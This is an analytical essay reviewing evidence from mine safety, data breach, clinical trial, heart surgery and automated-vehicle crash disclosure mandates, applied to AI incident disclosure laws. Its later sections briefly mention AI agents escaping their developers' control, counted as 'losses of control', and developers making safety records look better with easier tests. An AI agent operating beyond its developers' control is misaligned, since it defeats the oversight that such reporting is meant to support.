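On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The clause requires mine owners that are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to list their safety violations in quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at a mine, most of these companies must also announce it within four business days.

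All of this information was already public, because the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted violations and injuries online since 2000. But it listed them mine by mine, often under a subsidiary's name, so few investors would have added up a parent company's record. The case therefore isolates the effect of making public information more prominent.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. The data ran from 2002 to 2013, and the rule covered 151 companies. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year. A journal published a revised version of the working paper in 2017.

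| Outcome | Mines in the comparison | Change at covered mines relative to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | 2,726 covered, 23,533 not covered | −11% |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | 2,168 covered, 8,321 not covered | −13% |
| Coal produced per hour worked | Coal mines only, from 2006 | −7.1% |

A serious injury here means one that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence. Covered mines averaged about 1.45 such injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so the drop means roughly one fewer injury a year for every 530 workers.

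Inspectors were probably not just downgrading severe violations once these could hurt a company's share price, because minor citations, which companies don't have to report to investors, also fell. Public anger after Upper Big Branch, which might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones, is also a less likely explanation. Christensen and colleagues found that the two groups responded alike in 2006, when a similar disaster led to a safety law for all mines.

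The announcements did hurt the companies. When a company announced an imminent-danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent relative to the market over two trading days, starting with the announcement. Share prices had not measurably reacted when such orders appeared only on the agency's website. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that mutual funds' ownership fell more than twice as much when a company announced an order itself as when only the agency posted it.

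The pressure on mine owners thus came at least partly from investors. The study doesn't report whether any coal buyers left. The fall in output raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue, assuming a wage of $25 an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton. Most of that was probably the cost of working more safely, which private rivals did not have to bear. A rule that covers only part of an industry can therefore put the covered companies at a disadvantage even if no customer reads what they disclose.

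The study can't show how many companies ignored the rule, because the researchers identified covered mines by searching for the disclosures. Hiding a violation would have been difficult, though, since a federal inspector had already recorded it.

### Data breaches and identity theft

California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole or might have stolen their personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws. Legislators hoped that people, once warned, would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that embarrassment would push companies to improve their security.

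Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared states that had adopted these laws with states that had not yet done so. Using identity theft complaints made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

The true effect could be quite different. An earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. When they measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the effect was about 4 percent and hard to distinguish from chance. Stricter laws did not work noticeably better. Many people also did little in response to the warnings. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected accepted the company's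 offer of free credit monitoring.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examined particular clauses of state breach notification laws over about twenty years. It used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had a similar record before the law changed. Requiring companies to notify consumers reduced identity theft reports by about 3 to 5 percent, while requiring them to notify state regulators as well reduced reports by about 10 percent. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches appeared to increase reports by about 5 percent.

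These results support giving regulators a wide range of reports and the public a narrower one, but they remain open to dispute. Counts of breaches show no decrease after states adopted the laws, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says it is far from settled whether the laws work.

Breach counts are a poor measure of safety because disclosure laws bring hidden breaches into the statistics. Reported breaches rose while states were adopting these laws, as one would expect even if security had stayed the same. If California widens its definition of an AI incident, reports will probably rise too, but that alone won't mean that models have become more dangerous.

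Compliance with data breach notification laws is hard to measure because a company that hides a breach may leave no public trace. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), from the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, suggests that companies may not comply without oversight.

The commercial damage from disclosing a breach looks small. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found that share prices fell 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect soon faded. The retail group that owns TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 percent. As with Anthropic's growth, though, the rise in profit doesn't rule out a loss of business.

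### Clinical trials and a deadline without fines

Drug companies and universities have sometimes left unfavourable trial results unpublished, so doctors could overestimate how well a treatment worked. Under a 2007 law, the sponsors of many trials must post results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last measurement of the main outcome. In 2017, a federal rule clarified which trials the law covers and confirmed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

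*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers every trial on the register that was due to report results by September 16, 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 percent) had reported on time and another 964 had reported late, bringing the total to 63.8 percent. The share reporting on time had not improved since July 2018.

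The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any. The agency told them it wanted sponsors to comply voluntarily and would concentrate on the riskiest cases.

At $10,000 a day, a sponsor that was a year late would owe $3.65 million, more than California's maximum fine for a single violation by an AI developer. Detection was almost certain, because anyone could look up which results were missing, but sponsors had little reason to expect a fine. A missing AI transparency report would be just as visible, and it would cost the developer just as little if no attorney general sued.

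After adjusting for other characteristics, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting results on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. They were almost twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4 percent reported on time. A lack of staff or routine therefore probably explains more of the failures than commercial secrecy does, which is encouraging for large AI developers and supports Perault's worry about small ones. But companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported, so some may have withheld results deliberately.

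Later evidence suggests the problem persisted. The FDA sent its first public notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than three years after the first trial results were due under the new rule. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that about half had posted results late or not at all.

DeVito and colleagues measured reporting, so their study can't show whether patients received better treatment or whether sponsors lost business. The rule made one concession to commercial secrecy by letting sponsors delay reporting results for products that the FDA had not yet approved.

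### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in 1992, and both states also published figures for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of illness that the statistics missed. A surgeon could therefore lower their published death rate by refusing those patients, even if their surgery got no better.

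David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They used records from 1987 to 1994 for patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have much less influence over who has a heart attack, so this group shows whether care improved for everyone who might need it.

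After the report cards appeared, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, compared with those elsewhere. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest patients. Dranove and his colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

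Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate after bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' risk, had fallen from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Some of the improvement was probably real, since other researchers found that unadjusted death rates among New York's elderly bypass patients fell faster than the national rate. But neither figure includes the patients whom surgeons turned away. Hospitals also recorded more risk factors, which made the adjusted death rate look better. The share of bypass patients listed as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7 percent in 1989 to about 17 percent in 1991.

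Some hospitals did lose business because of the report cards. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum found in 2004 that New York hospitals lost about a tenth of their bypass operations in the year after the state first identified them as having high mortality. Since every hospital's results were public, these hospitals lost patients because of their own poor records, not because their rivals stayed silent. A disclosure mandate isn't meant to prevent losses of this kind.

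An AI developer could make its safety record look better by choosing easier tests, much as a hospital can by turning away sicker patients. If a state published how many times each developer lost control of its agents per thousand hours of testing, a developer could lower its rate by adding hours of harmless office tasks. Officials could prevent this by comparing developers on the same tasks, just as Dranove and his colleagues followed all the heart-attack patients.

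### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated-driving companies are the closest parallel to AI developers, because they compete on the knowledge that makes their products safe. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Its Standing General Order covers automated systems that do all the driving in some conditions, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

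Companies had to report a crash if the system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed several of the requirements:

| Requirement | Original order | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after the company learns of the crash | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crashes in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
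| Minor crashes of fully automated vehicles | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000 |

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can claim that three parts contain confidential business information: the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. In the first four years of published reports, Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for all three. A reader could learn where and when a Tesla crashed and how badly people were hurt, but not what the software did. Waymo generally did not claim confidentiality for its written accounts.

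The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld details. In 2025, Reuters reported that Tesla had asked the court to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software and hardware performed. The argument is plausible, and it resembles what engineers told Sandhaus and colleagues in 2023, two years after the order took effect.

Optional confidentiality lets a company withhold some information while its rivals disclose theirs, which a mandate is meant to prevent. Waymo and Tesla are subject to the same order, but Waymo publishes much more information that journalists and competitors can use. SB 53 creates a similar risk by letting developers decide what to redact before publication.

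The published totals are also hard to compare. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned that companies learn about crashes in different ways. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore look worse than one that doesn't, even if its system is no more dangerous.

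The order also doesn't require companies to report how far people drove with each system on. Thirty crashes in 30 million miles is a better record than ten in 5 million, but a list of crashes makes it look worse. Consistent with the theory of unraveling, Waymo publishes its own mileage and crash rates, which it says compare well with those of human drivers.

Nobody knows how many crashes companies have failed to report. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection. The clearest violation involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million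 civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

Those fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. California suspended the company's permits to operate driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because officials said it had misrepresented the cars' safety, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Some of this damage came from the crash itself rather than the concealment. But a company that needs a permit has much more to lose by misleading regulators than an AI developer that can sell its models without one.

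NHTSA has used the reports to find dangers. In October 2024, it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after identifying four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. But the order took effect for all the companies at about the same time, so researchers had no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. No study has isolated the order's effect on crash rates, and no one has measured how many sales a carmaker lost because of its reports.

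### What the stronger rules had in common

Mining offers the best evidence that disclosure improved safety, and it was also the case in which companies had least control over the records.

| Case | Who measured the outcome | Enforcement | Ways to look better without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Federal inspectors recorded violations; companies reported injuries | Inspections at least twice a year at surface mines and four times underground | Persuade an inspector to be lenient, or sell dangerous mines to a private company |
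| Data breaches | The company that suffered the breach | Varied by state; maximum civil penalties ran from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida | Keep the breach secret or classify it as harmless |
| Clinical trials | The sponsor, but a public register exposed missing results | Fines available; none found by September 2019 | Post bad results late or never |
| Heart surgery | Hospitals supplied records, which the states analysed | States published every hospital's results | Refuse very sick patients or record more risk factors |
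| Automated vehicles | The company, though police and victims often knew of serious crashes | Federal fines, investigations and recalls; California could also suspend permits | Redact the account, omit details or monitor less |

Christensen and colleagues found no sign that listed companies sold more of their most dangerous mines to private owners after the rule. Good measurement isn't enough, though. In the heart-surgery case, the states could count deaths reliably, but hospitals changed which patients they treated.

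AI disclosure under current state laws combines two of the weaker arrangements. An incident inside a lab is like a data breach because the developer may be the only one who knows about it. Test results are like surgeons' death rates because the developer can influence how hard the test is, just as surgeons can influence how hard their cases are. The Illinois audits will probably do more to address hidden or false records than easy tests.

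### The missing measurement of the competitive penalty

None of the studies of these five cases measured the competitive penalty for disclosure both before and after a mandate, and no study of any other industry appears to have done so. Such a study would have to estimate how much business a company lost when it disclosed alone, and then how much it lost once its rivals had to disclose too.

The studies measured losses that can remain when everyone must disclose, such as lower share prices, higher labour costs and patients leaving hospitals with poor records. The work on fracking and European company accounts measured copying and innovation. None of this research measured customers lost to rivals that don't disclose, so the claim that a common duty to disclose removes this penalty rests on economic reasoning rather than a measured before-and-after change.

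Such a study is hard to do because few companies disclose bad news on their own before a law requires it. Those that do may be unusually safe or trusted, so their losses may not show what an ordinary company would lose. AI offers a better opportunity than most industries because several developers published unfavourable test results before 2026, but researchers would need those developers' sales records from that period.

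### Few developers, changing models and rare disasters

Researchers could compare thousands of mines and 50 states, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. The state laws cover nearly all of them at once, leaving no similar group of developers outside the rules for comparison. If one company improved its monitoring for reasons unrelated to the laws, it could change the results for the whole industry.

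AI products also change faster than mines or bypass operations. A developer may replace its leading model several times in a year, so a change in incidents after a disclosure law takes effect may not be due to the law. Incidents could fall because a new model behaves better or is given easier work, or rise because it does more without supervision.

Severe harms are too rare for researchers to detect a modest improvement. Suppose a law reduced serious AI incidents by 13 percent, the same as the fall in mining injuries. If the incidents occurred independently, researchers would need records of about 440 incidents before the law and 385 after it for the drop to be twice its typical random error. If the industry had ten incidents a year before the law, that would take 44 years of records before it and another 44 after.

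Near misses would provide evidence much sooner. If five developers each recorded 80 losses of control a year, a figure based on OpenAI's count, researchers would have 400 cases after one year. But each company would also have to report how long its agents ran, what tasks they performed and how closely it watched them. NHTSA's crash totals lack this kind of information.
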